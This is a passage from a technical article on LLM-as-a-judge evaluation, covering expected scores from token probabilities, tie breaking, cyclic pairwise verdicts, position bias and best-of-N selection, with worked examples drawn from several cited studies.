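| Response | 6 | 7 | 8 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.095 | 0.475 | 0.380 | 0.050 |
| Y | 0.285 | 0.570 | 0.095 | 0.050 |

At temperature 0, both responses get a 7. Leaving out the 5% of probability on other tokens and dividing the rest by 0.95 gives the scores 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for X, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for Y. X's expected score is therefore 6×0.1 + 7×0.5 + 8×0.4 = 7.3, and Y's is 6×0.3 + 7×0.6 + 8×0.1 = 6.8, so X leads by half a point.

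*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether such leads indicate the better response. The study used four judges and two datasets in which people or the dataset's creators had identified the better of two responses. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The average over the probabilities was more accurate than the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 cases across pointwise and pairwise settings.

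The table shows the pointwise results for RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy of the most probable mark and the second is the accuracy of the expected score.

| Judge | Mark only | Explanation before the mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% → 88.0% | 85.1% → 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% → 79.3% | 69.6% → 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% → 72.1% | 60.4% → 63.8% |
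| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% → 75.2% | 64.3% → 64.6% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most probable marks tied on 17% of the pairs, and the expected score chose the better response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half a point, so raising accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 72% adds 3.7 percentage points, close to the observed gain of 4.0. Llama's marks tied on 35% of the pairs, and the expected score chose the better response in 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

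When Wang and colleagues extended the scale from 9 marks to 99, the accuracy of the most probable mark fell for GPT-4o and hardly changed for Llama. Ties increased from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o but fell from 35% to 24% for Llama. The lack of improvement in accuracy is consistent with the finding that a 0–100 scale provides only 7 to 12 effective levels, since a nine-mark scale already offers about that many.

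Rounding the result also loses much of the gain. On the nine-mark scale, rounding to the nearest whole mark reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 85.2% and Llama's from 79.3% to 75.0%. A benchmark should therefore store the unrounded result.

The expected score also has weaknesses. It treats all neighbouring marks as equally far apart, and it comes out as 7 whether the judge puts all its probability on 7 or splits it evenly between 5 and 9. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty for the chance of a low mark, but this raised accuracy only slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

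### When the expected score adds little

The method needs the token probabilities, which not every provider reveals. The alternative is to sample repeatedly, as *G-EVAL* does, but this requires many calls. In the example above, the marks for X and Y have standard deviations of about 0.6. With 20 samples of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.2, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.5 but not one of 0.1.

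The expected score also helps little when nearly all the probability falls on one mark. If a judge gives a 7 with probability 0.998 and an 8 with probability 0.002, the expected score is 7.002. Differences in the third decimal place may come only from the rounding effects that change probabilities between runs.

A written explanation makes this more likely. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's marks had an average standard deviation equivalent to 0.8 marks on the nine-mark scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Once the judge has written that a response is "accurate but incomplete", the mark is almost settled. But another run might have produced a different explanation and a different mark, so the uncertainty may remain. Capturing it would require sampling several complete explanations and averaging their scores, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

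Their results favour asking for the mark alone in pointwise scoring. Pairwise comparison can be different, especially with small judges. When Prometheus 2 had to choose between two MT-Bench responses without writing an explanation, its accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. The four judges date from 2024, and the study didn't test models that reason at length before every answer. With such models, it is worth checking how spread out the probabilities are before relying on expected scores.

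### Compression that keeps the order and compression that loses it

A narrow range of scores isn't always a problem. Suppose four responses would score 4.2, 5.6, 7.0 and 8.4 on a well-used scale, but a judge's expected scores for them are 6.2, 6.6, 7.0 and 7.4. The order is intact, and multiplying each score by 3.5 and then subtracting 17.5 recovers the scores on the well-used scale. If the judge returns only whole numbers, the scores become 6, 7, 7 and 7, so the last three responses tie and recalibration can't separate them.

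Compression can make a ranking less precise even when it keeps the responses in the same order. In the example, the gap between neighbouring responses shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.4. If the random variation in the scores stays the same, measuring the smaller gap with the same relative precision takes about 12 times as many runs, because (1.4/0.4)² = 12.25. Multiplying the scores by 3.5 to restore the gap doesn't help, because it enlarges the random variation by the same factor.

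A judge that gives many responses the same score can still rank models. Suppose a judge can only accept or reject, and it accepts 70% of one model's responses and 60% of another's. Over 500 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about three percentage points if the verdicts are independent, so the ten-point gap is clear. The same verdicts would be nearly useless for choosing the best of four responses to one prompt. If the judge accepts every response from both models, adding prompts can break the tie only if some are hard enough to produce rejections.

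To tell which kind of compression is present, a builder can take responses that received the same mark and compare their expected scores or their average scores over repeated runs. If these finer scores are higher for responses people consider good than for those they consider bad, the judge still distinguishes them, and the ranking should use the finer scores. GPT-4o passed this test, as its expected scores ordered 72% of the tied pairs correctly. If the finer scores also tie, or order the responses no better than chance, the builder needs harder prompts, a more specific rubric or another judge.

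## Finding cycles in pairwise verdicts

Even compressed scores put responses in an order, though some may tie, but pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, as they did for the three answers about autumn leaves. Detecting a cycle requires comparing at least three responses to the same prompt with one another. A benchmark that compares every model only with a baseline therefore can't reveal cycles, even if the judge would produce many.

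### Cycles and tie contradictions

If the judge must name a winner, comparing every pair among three responses has 2×2×2 = 8 possible outcomes. Six are orders from best to worst, and two are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. Once the judge has compared every pair, longer cycles don't need a separate search, because each one contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do.

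Allowing ties raises the number of outcomes to 27. Of these, 13 fit a ranking with ties, two are cycles and 12 are tie contradictions. In six of the 12, the judge calls two pairs equal but names a winner in the third, which needn't be a mistake if the two gaps were too small to notice. In the other six, the judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C equal. That is harder to excuse, because the gap between A and C should be larger than either gap the judge noticed.

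### Counting cycles from the number of wins

Suppose a judge compares every pair among five responses, with no ties.

| Response | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R, S, T | 4 |
| Q | R, S | 2 |
| R | S, T | 2 |
| S | T | 1 |
| T | Q | 1 |

Five responses make 10 triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two, and in a cycle none does, so counting these winners gives the number of triples without a cycle. A response that wins *a* comparisons beats both others in *a*(*a*−1)/2 triples, which is 6 for P, 1 each for Q and R, and 0 for S and T. Eight triples therefore have no cycle, and the other two are cyclic.

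The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith published an equivalent formula in 1940. For n responses, the number of cyclic triples is

d = n(n−1)(2n−1)/12 − ½Σa²

In the example, this is 15 − ½(16 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 2. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus d divided by the largest number of cycles that n responses can produce, which is (n³−n)/24 for odd n and (n³−4n)/24 for even n. Five responses can produce at most five cycles, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A judge without cycles scores 1. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend the coefficient as a check on LLM judges because it needs only the verdicts.

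The two cycles in the table are Q, R, T and Q, S, T. Both depend on T's win over Q, and reversing that verdict leaves the order P, Q, R, S, T with no cycles. There can therefore be more cycles than verdicts that need to change. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting triples only by its simplicity and convenience.

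The formula doesn't work with ties. Iida, who adapted the test to allow ties, notes that the original was for tables without them. With a computer, it is easier to check every triple of responses against the 14 contradictory patterns, and eight responses make only 56 triples.

### What chance produces

A judge that flips a coin for every pair produces cycles in 25% of triples on average, since two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles. A judge that is only slightly more accurate than chance produces almost as many. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge picks the better response in each pair 60% of the time, independently. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has probability 0.6×0.6×0.4 = 0.144, and the opposite cycle has probability 0.4×0.4×0.6 = 0.096, so 24% of triples are cyclic on average.

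| Chance of A over B | Chance of B over C | Chance of A over C | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 19% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 73% |

In the last two rows, the judge's usual verdicts form a cycle because it prefers C to A more often than not. When its preferences are weak, it produces cycles 28% of the time, compared with 24% for a judge with equally weak preferences but a consistent order, so we can't distinguish the two judges from a single run.

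The coefficient of consistency should also be compared with chance. With five responses, coin flips average 2.5 cyclic triples and produce two or fewer, which means a coefficient of at least 0.6, 47% of the time. A coefficient of 0.6 on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the judge can distinguish the responses. The average coefficient from coin flips also falls as the number of responses grows, from 0.5 with five to 0.3 with eight and 0.09 with 30, so coefficients from tournaments of different sizes aren't comparable. Averaging the coefficient over many prompts with the same number of responses gives a usable figure.

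### Telling noise from a cyclic preference

Psychologists faced this problem long before LLM judges existed, because people also choose differently when they see the same options again. They repeated each choice and looked at the majorities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Amos Tversky argued in 1969 that inconsistency alone can't explain a violation, since random errors make a preference less reliable but don't reverse the majority.

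The test for an LLM judge might use 25 runs per pair. If A beats B in 22 runs, B beats C in 21 and C beats A in 20, the cycle is unlikely to be noise. A judge with no preference between A and C would have only a 0.2% chance of choosing C in at least 20 of the 25 runs. Ten runs are too few for close cases, because a judge with no preference would have a 17% chance of choosing C in at least seven of them.

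Testing all triples this way takes many judge calls, so a builder might test only those that formed a cycle in the first run. The test should then use new runs, because the first verdicts on these triples were selected for being cyclic. It should also use a temperature above 0 or the judge's token probabilities, because at temperature 0 a judge can repeat the same cycle every time even if all three verdicts are close calls.

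In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that violating weak stochastic transitivity doesn't imply an intransitive preference. A mixture of consistent orders can also produce a violation. In the autumn-leaves example, accuracy, completeness and clarity each gave a different order. A judge that picked one of these criteria at random for each run would follow a consistent order every time, yet A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, each in two-thirds of runs.

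Any single order can satisfy at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so under a mixture of orders the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. In the example with 25 runs, the sum is 0.88 + 0.84 + 0.80 = 2.52, which is too far above 2 to be chance.

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) write that earlier research had struggled to separate "true violations" from "random errors". Some human cycles do seem to be true violations. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) designed sets of lotteries in which each lottery tends to pay more than the next, and the last tends to pay more than the first. A cycle could be the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations based on random but transitive choice.

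Someone building a ranking only needs to know whether the majority verdicts form a cycle, while psychologists also want to know whether the cause is a mixture of orders or a truly cyclic preference. More runs of the same judge won't remove a cycle in the majority verdicts, whatever its cause. If the majority verdicts are consistent, averaging over runs will eventually remove the cycles that appear in individual runs.

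### Contradictions on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues measured contradictions on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts for four sets of three models, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They averaged the probabilities from four calls per pair, two in each order, and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They counted contradictions involving ties as well as cycles. They then repeated the count without the tie range, so almost any lead counted as a win and nearly all the remaining contradictions were cycles.

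| Models, with AlpacaEval win rates | GPT-4-Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5 72B (27%), Mistral 7B (15%) | 3.98% | 21.37% | 0.25% | 1.12% |
| Yi 34B (30%), Qwen1.5 72B (27%), Mistral 7B (15%) | 3.98% | 22.86% | 0.99% | 1.86% |
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5 72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%) | 5.96% | 22.48% | 1.24% | 0.25% |
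| Qwen1.5 72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%), GPT-4 of March 2023 (22%) | 8.45% | 20.87% | 2.86% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most often on the three models closest in strength. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they examined every set of three among 20 models. Random error would produce this pattern, since close pairs are the hardest to judge.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, looks far less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo only when ties are counted. At least nine in ten of its contradictions involved a tie, and on two of the four sets it produced fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo. It mostly chose by position, so averaging the two orders left many probabilities near 0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that its remaining preferences reflect other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, which put responses in a consistent order.

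Two of the 14 contradictory patterns listed in the paper are misprints, so the list needs checking before anyone uses it to reproduce the count. In one of them, B beats both A and C, and A beats C, which gives the consistent order B, A, C.

Contradictions on individual prompts don't always produce a cycle among models. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all prompts, none of the 1,140 sets of three models formed a cycle, although the ranking still depended on the choice of baseline. When they used one randomly chosen call per comparison instead of the average of four, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

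### Position bias and the judge's instructions

Much of the inconsistency coincides with position bias. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the three closest models, it favoured the same response in both orders for all three pairs on 217 of the 805 prompts. It contradicted itself on one of those prompts (0.5%), compared with 67 of the other 588 (11%).

Part of this difference may arise because prompts with stable verdicts are also those with clear differences in quality, where any judge would make fewer errors. But averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%, depending on the models, compared with using a random order. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's contradictions because it created so many ties.

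Xu and colleagues argue that position bias can't be the only cause of contradictions, since some remain where the order of the responses doesn't change which one the judge prefers. They suggest that the judge uses different criteria for different pairs when responses are close. For the closest set of models and the standard prompt, the evidence for this is a single AlpacaEval prompt.

They also tried five other ways of instructing GPT-4-Turbo to judge these three models. Some required it to reason in writing before giving its verdict (chain of thought). Others gave it a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for the task.

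| Instruction to the judge | Prompts with the same preferences in both orders | Contradictions, tie band | Contradictions, no band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

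The checklist made little difference when the judge gave only a verdict. Contradictions fell from 68 to 64, which could easily be chance, and the number without the tie band didn't change. When the judge also wrote out its reasoning, the checklist came with more contradictions.

Reasoning before the verdict reduced position bias but doubled the number of contradictions. This may be because reasoning in writing pushes each call's probability towards 0 or 1, as it does in pointwise scoring. When four such calls split two against two, their average is close to 0.5 and counts as a tie. Averaging extreme probabilities also gives a coarser measurement than averaging moderate ones, so the result can more easily land on the wrong side. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

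Allowing ties increased position bias. It also raised the number of contradictions from 47 to 92 when they were counted without the tie band. Counted with the band, contradictions fell slightly, from 153 to 144, unless the judge also had a checklist. So the effect of a tie option depends partly on how near-ties are counted. Averaging both orders reduces contradictions more than any of these instructions does.

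### A measure without a threshold

A yes-or-no count of cycles treats nearly identical verdicts differently. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.8. Without a tie band, a probability of 0.49 for A over C makes a cycle and 0.51 doesn't, although both are much too low to be consistent with the first two preferences.

Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each probability lies from the value that the other two imply. They convert a probability p into log-odds, s = ln(p/(1−p)), which measures the gap in quality between two responses. Gaps add up, so the gap between A and B should equal the gap between A and C minus the gap between B and C. The implied probability of A over B is therefore

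1/(1 + e^(s_BC − s_AC))

The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, as s_AC − s_BC, which would turn an implied 0.8 into 0.2. In the example, the two gaps are each 1.39, so the gap between A and C should be 2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94.

They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed and implied probabilities for each pair and average the three values. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1. The result is 0 if A beats C with probability 0.94, 0.24 if the probability is 0.51, and 0.26 if it is 0.49, so moving from just above 0.5 to just below it makes little difference. For GPT-4-Turbo, the average rose from 0.112 for the most widely spaced models to 0.143 for the closest. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it stayed between 0.259 and 0.265.

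A drawback of the soft measure is that it penalises verdicts that fit a ranking but not the formula. With probabilities of 0.9 for A over B and 0.9 for B over C, the formula implies 0.988 for A over C. A judge that gives 0.95 gets a penalty, although its verdicts clearly rank A first, B second and C third.

### Later measurements, and why their rates differ

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, counted cycles among answers to questions that need several sentences of explanation. Each judge compared every pair three times at temperature 0, and the majority decided the verdict. The share of triples that formed a cycle was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper doesn't state how many triples it tested, so the precision of these figures is unknown.

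Jahan and colleagues also classed some triples as untestable. If B beats both A and C, for example, no verdict on A and C can create a cycle. If the percentages leave out those triples, they are not comparable with percentages of all triples. Random verdicts would produce cycles in 25% of all triples but 50% of the testable ones, because once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, a coin flip on the last pair produces a cycle half the time.

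Cycles can look rare or common depending on whether one counts triples or articles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight systems' summaries of 30 news articles on four criteria, picking a winner each time. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one. Gupta and Kumar take this as a sign that unreliability is widespread despite the low averages.

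The percentage of articles with a cycle is much higher than the percentage of cyclic triples, mostly because each article has many triples. Eight summaries make 56 triples per article. If 0.8% of triples are cyclic and the cycles occur at random, 1 − 0.992⁵⁶ = 36% of articles will contain at least one. Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 0.8% on coherence, and 33% of its articles contained a cycle.

The figures for individual articles are still useful for finding where cycles cluster. Mistral Small 3.1 had a cycle rate of 4.1% on coherence. If those cycles were scattered at random, about 90% of articles would have at least one, but only half did. On the worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, compared with an average of 14 for coin flips. A person could check that article before anyone uses its verdicts.

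Another approach is to count the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, on 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question, and may declare ties. Six models of very different strength wrote the answers in the easy set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set.

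| Judge | Pairs whose verdict changes with the order, easy / hard | Minimum changes out of 30, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% / 25.0% | 1.09 / 4.08 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% / 43.6% | 2.16 / 6.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.0% / 46.0% | 2.49 / 7.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% / 57.3% | 3.41 / 8.87 |

The minimum number of changes mostly measures position bias, although Feng and colleagues present it as a test of logic across the whole set of answers. If a judge's verdicts on a pair differ when the order is swapped, at least one of the two has to be changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts differed on 25.0% of the 15 pairs per question in the hard set, which accounts for at least 3.75 of its 4.08 changes per question. For all 13 general-purpose judges in the study, order swaps account for at least 89% of the changes. A judge that always chose the first answer would need 15 changes per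 question without preferring any answer to another, while a cycle among three answers that appeared in both orders would need only two.

In one of their experiments, a judge wrote its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair, so that the criteria wouldn't shift between comparisons. The share of order-dependent verdicts fell by 16.1% and the minimum number of changes by 11.0%. Fixed criteria seem to reduce position bias, but the other contradictions can't have fallen by as much, or the minimum would also have dropped by about 16%.

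Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate-level students on 50 questions. The students needed an average of 6.52 changes on the hard set, about as many as GPT-5 Chat. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so this figure includes disagreement between people and doesn't show how often one person contradicts themselves.

The published rates therefore answer different questions, and chance alone gives each of them a different value.

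| Study | What it counts | Result of random verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Triples with a cycle or tie contradiction | 52% if win, loss and tie are equally likely |
| Jahan and colleagues | Triples with a cycle | 25%, or 50% if untestable triples are left out |
| Gupta and Kumar | Triples with a cycle | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Articles with at least one cycle | Over 99.9% |
| Feng and colleagues | Verdicts to change, out of 30 | At least 7.5 on average if there are no ties |

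*TrustJudge* adds another definition by counting contradictions in larger groups of responses. Even with one definition, the rate depends on how similar the responses are, how many calls produce each verdict and whether the judge saw both orders. GPT-4o's 4.7% and GPT-4-Turbo's 8.45% therefore don't show that GPT-4o is more consistent. To compare judges, a builder has to give them the same responses and count contradictions the same way.

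### Whether fewer cycles mean a better ranking

A judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles, so it gets a perfect coefficient of consistency even if the longest answers are bad. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect a perfectly consistent bias.

If the responses have a true order, the number of errors is at least the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to remove the contradictions. Across 13 judges, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between this minimum and the judges' error rates on questions with known answers. A simpler measure, the share of verdicts that depended on the order in which the responses were shown, had a correlation of 0.89, so there is no sign that cycles added information. The judges also ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which almost any test of quality would separate.

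Among judges of similar strength, the link is much weaker. In Jahan and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had three times GPT-4o's rate of violations, but it agreed with human preferences on 68.3% of pairs, against 69.4% for GPT-4o. In Gupta and Kumar's study, Llama 3.1 70B had the fewest cycles on coherence, yet its ranking of the eight systems by win rate had a Kendall's tau of 0.571 with the human ranking, against 0.714 for GPT-4o mini. About 96% of Mistral Small's triples were free of cycles, but its tau was only 0.071, so it ordered 15 pairs of systems as humans did and 13 the opposite way.

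Removing the cycles didn't reliably help either. Gupta and Kumar compared ranking by win rate with choosing the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. The second method raised tau for one judge, lowered it for another and made no difference for the other two. Each change came from a single pair of systems, so the test was too small to show a modest benefit.

Cycles also differ from instability between runs. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide which of two people should have priority, using records of homeless households and emergency patients. In each run, the models compared a random 40% of the pairs in each of four datasets. Llama 3 8B had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest on three, yet its rankings agreed best between runs on all four.

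The number of comparisons helps explain this. In their simulations, where judges made random errors around a true order, two runs with a coefficient of 0.5 had a tau of about 0.55 when ranking 20 items and 0.79 when ranking 100. With 100 items, each item's place depended on 99 comparisons instead of 19, so more of the errors cancelled out.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed the same as they increased the number of people in the comparison, whereas it fell in their simulations. They conclude that the judges' errors don't depend on how far apart two cases are, but their design can't support that conclusion. They drew the smaller groups at random from the same people, so the expected share of cyclic triples is the same in those groups as in the full set, whatever causes the errors.

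They advise starting with about 30 items, comparing all 435 pairs and calculating the coefficient before paying for a full ranking. If the budget doesn't allow every pair, a random selection is enough, provided the count uses only triples whose three pairs were all compared. With 40% of pairs, about 0.4³ = 6.4% of the triples are usable, or 260 of the 4,060 among 30 items.

They add that no amount of further data will repair a low coefficient. This is true when the judge's majority verdicts form a cycle, but their own simulations show that more data can remove cycles caused by random error. Before rejecting a judge with many cycles, a builder should repeat the comparisons in both orders and see how many cycles remain.

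## Choosing between scoring and comparing

A builder can avoid cycles by scoring each response once and ranking by score, since numbers always have an order. The drawback is ties, which are common even on a 0–100 scale. Comparing responses directly separates most close pairs, but the verdicts can form cycles and may depend on which response comes first. Comparing also takes many more calls. Scoring eight responses takes eight calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56.

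### How scores can form a cycle

Scores rule out cycles only if each response keeps the same score in every comparison. Suppose a team requests new scores for each comparison. It gets 8 for A and 7 for B, then 8 for B and 7 for C, then 8 for C and 7 for A. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although each response received one 7 and one 8. If all three responses are equally likely to receive any given score and the team breaks ties at random, 25% of such triples form a cycle, the same rate as if coin flips decided each comparison.

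Repeating the process doesn't always help. Suppose the judge gives A a 2, 4 or 9, B a 1, 6 or 8, and C a 3, 5 or 7, each with probability one third. A outscores B in five of the nine possible combinations, and B outscores C and C outscores A equally often. A majority vote over many new pairs of scores would therefore produce a cycle, even though all three responses average 5. Real judges are unlikely to spread their scores this way. Storing one score or one average per response and using it in every comparison prevents both problems.

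### Conflicts between scores and comparisons

A judge can be consistent when scoring and when comparing, yet its scores can contradict its comparisons, as when response C scored lower than A but beat it in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues developed *TrustJudge* to reduce these conflicts, cycles and tie contradictions. They collected answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions from models ranging from Alpaca 13B to GPT-4o. Judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of them in both orders. The conflict ratio is the share of 10,800 pairs in which the scores and the comparison disagree, including pairs with equal scores but a clear winner in the comparison.

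For scoring, *TrustJudge* has the judge use a 100-point scale, calculates the expected score and converts it to the original scale. For comparisons, it adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across both orders. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.30 when A comes first, and gives A 0.40 and B 0.45 when B comes first, with the rest on a tie. The usual rule records a tie because the winner changes with the order. The sums are 1.00 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for a tie, so A wins under *TrustJudge*.

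An alternative to adding the probabilities is to keep the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. With Llama 3.1 70B, this worked almost as well.

The table shows the results before and after the remedies. The last two columns give the share of sets of four or five responses that contained at least one cycle or tie contradiction.

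| Judge | Conflict ratio | Contradictory sets of four | Contradictory sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

Part of the fall in conflicts follows from the definition. If a judge uses five marks equally often, 20% of pairs tie, and all those ties count as conflicts if the judge always picks a winner when comparing. Breaking the ties at random would match the comparison half the time and lower the conflict ratio by ten points, more than the 8.4-point improvement for Llama 3.1 70B. Expected scores separate tied responses better than random numbers do, but we can't tell how much better from the conflict ratio.

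Most of the improvement came from simply using the score probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested a version of *G-EVAL* that uses these probabilities without their additions, and it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's conflict ratio to 15.8%. The benefit also varied by subject. On mathematics questions, the average ratio for three smaller judges was 19.4% before the remedy and 19.6% after it.

The fall in contradictions has a similar explanation. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, but picks whichever of A and C comes first. The usual rule records a tie between A and C, which contradicts the other two verdicts. Adding the probabilities will usually produce a winner, which removes the contradiction if it is A but creates a cycle if it is C. Removing ties reduces contradictions even for a judge that answers at random. When wins, losses and ties are equally likely, 99% of sets of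 five contain a contradiction, compared with 88% when every verdict names a winner.

Counting whole sets also inflates these rates, as counting articles with a cycle did. If the contradictions were scattered at random over the ten triples in each set of five, the drop from 15.2% to 4.4% of sets would correspond to a drop from about 1.6% to 0.45% of triples.

The remedies did make the comparisons slightly more accurate. The share of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts that matched the reference rose from 80.4% to 81.6%, and GPT-4o's rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. Some of this gain is automatic, because a tie counts as an error whenever the reference names a winner. But the remedies need only access to token probabilities and no extra calls, so they are worth using even if the judge has not become four times as consistent.

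Anyone who implements the scoring remedy should use the ordinary expected score. The published formula applies an exponential function to the probabilities, which on a five-point scale would turn a 5 into about 3.5 even when the judge is certain of the 5. The accompanying text describes a more conventional calculation, so the formula may be a notation error.

### What ties cost when choosing one response

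When scoring and comparing disagree, finding out which is right requires an outside reference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used one to test how well a judge picks the best of several answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 gave scores from 0 to 100 to four responses for each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Three responses came from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The reference was a quality label between 0 and 1 that came with the dataset, and Landesberg took these labels as given.

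GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available scores, and 66.5% of pairs tied. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so the choice among them was random.

Landesberg measures the loss with a recovery rate, which is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves. Suppose four responses have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice gives 0.7425 on average, and perfect choice gives 0.90. A judge that gives the first two the same top score gets 0.80 on average, so its recovery rate is (0.80 − 0.7425)/(0.90 − 0.7425) = 37%. Choosing by GPT-5's scores had a recovery rate of 21.0% and picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

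A common check would have missed this weakness. Across all prompts and responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels, which may look acceptable. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

| Response | Reference label | Judge's score |
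|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, A | 0.9 | 85 |
| Easy prompt, B | 0.8 | 90 |
| Hard prompt, A | 0.4 | 50 |
| Hard prompt, B | 0.3 | 55 |

The correlation across the four rows is 0.94, yet the judge prefers the worse answer for both prompts. To remove the effect of the prompt, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and labels. The resulting within-prompt correlation was 0.27 for GPT-5. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels.

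Five other judges, tested on 500 prompts, also had lower correlations within prompts than across them. Some still chose well from scores alone. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 18.6%.

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly, allowing ties, and compared the results with GPT-5's scores for the same pairs.

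| Result on 7,000 pairs | From separate scores | From direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when one response wins | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery of the possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the labels differed. Direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these responses apart, even though it gave them equal scores.

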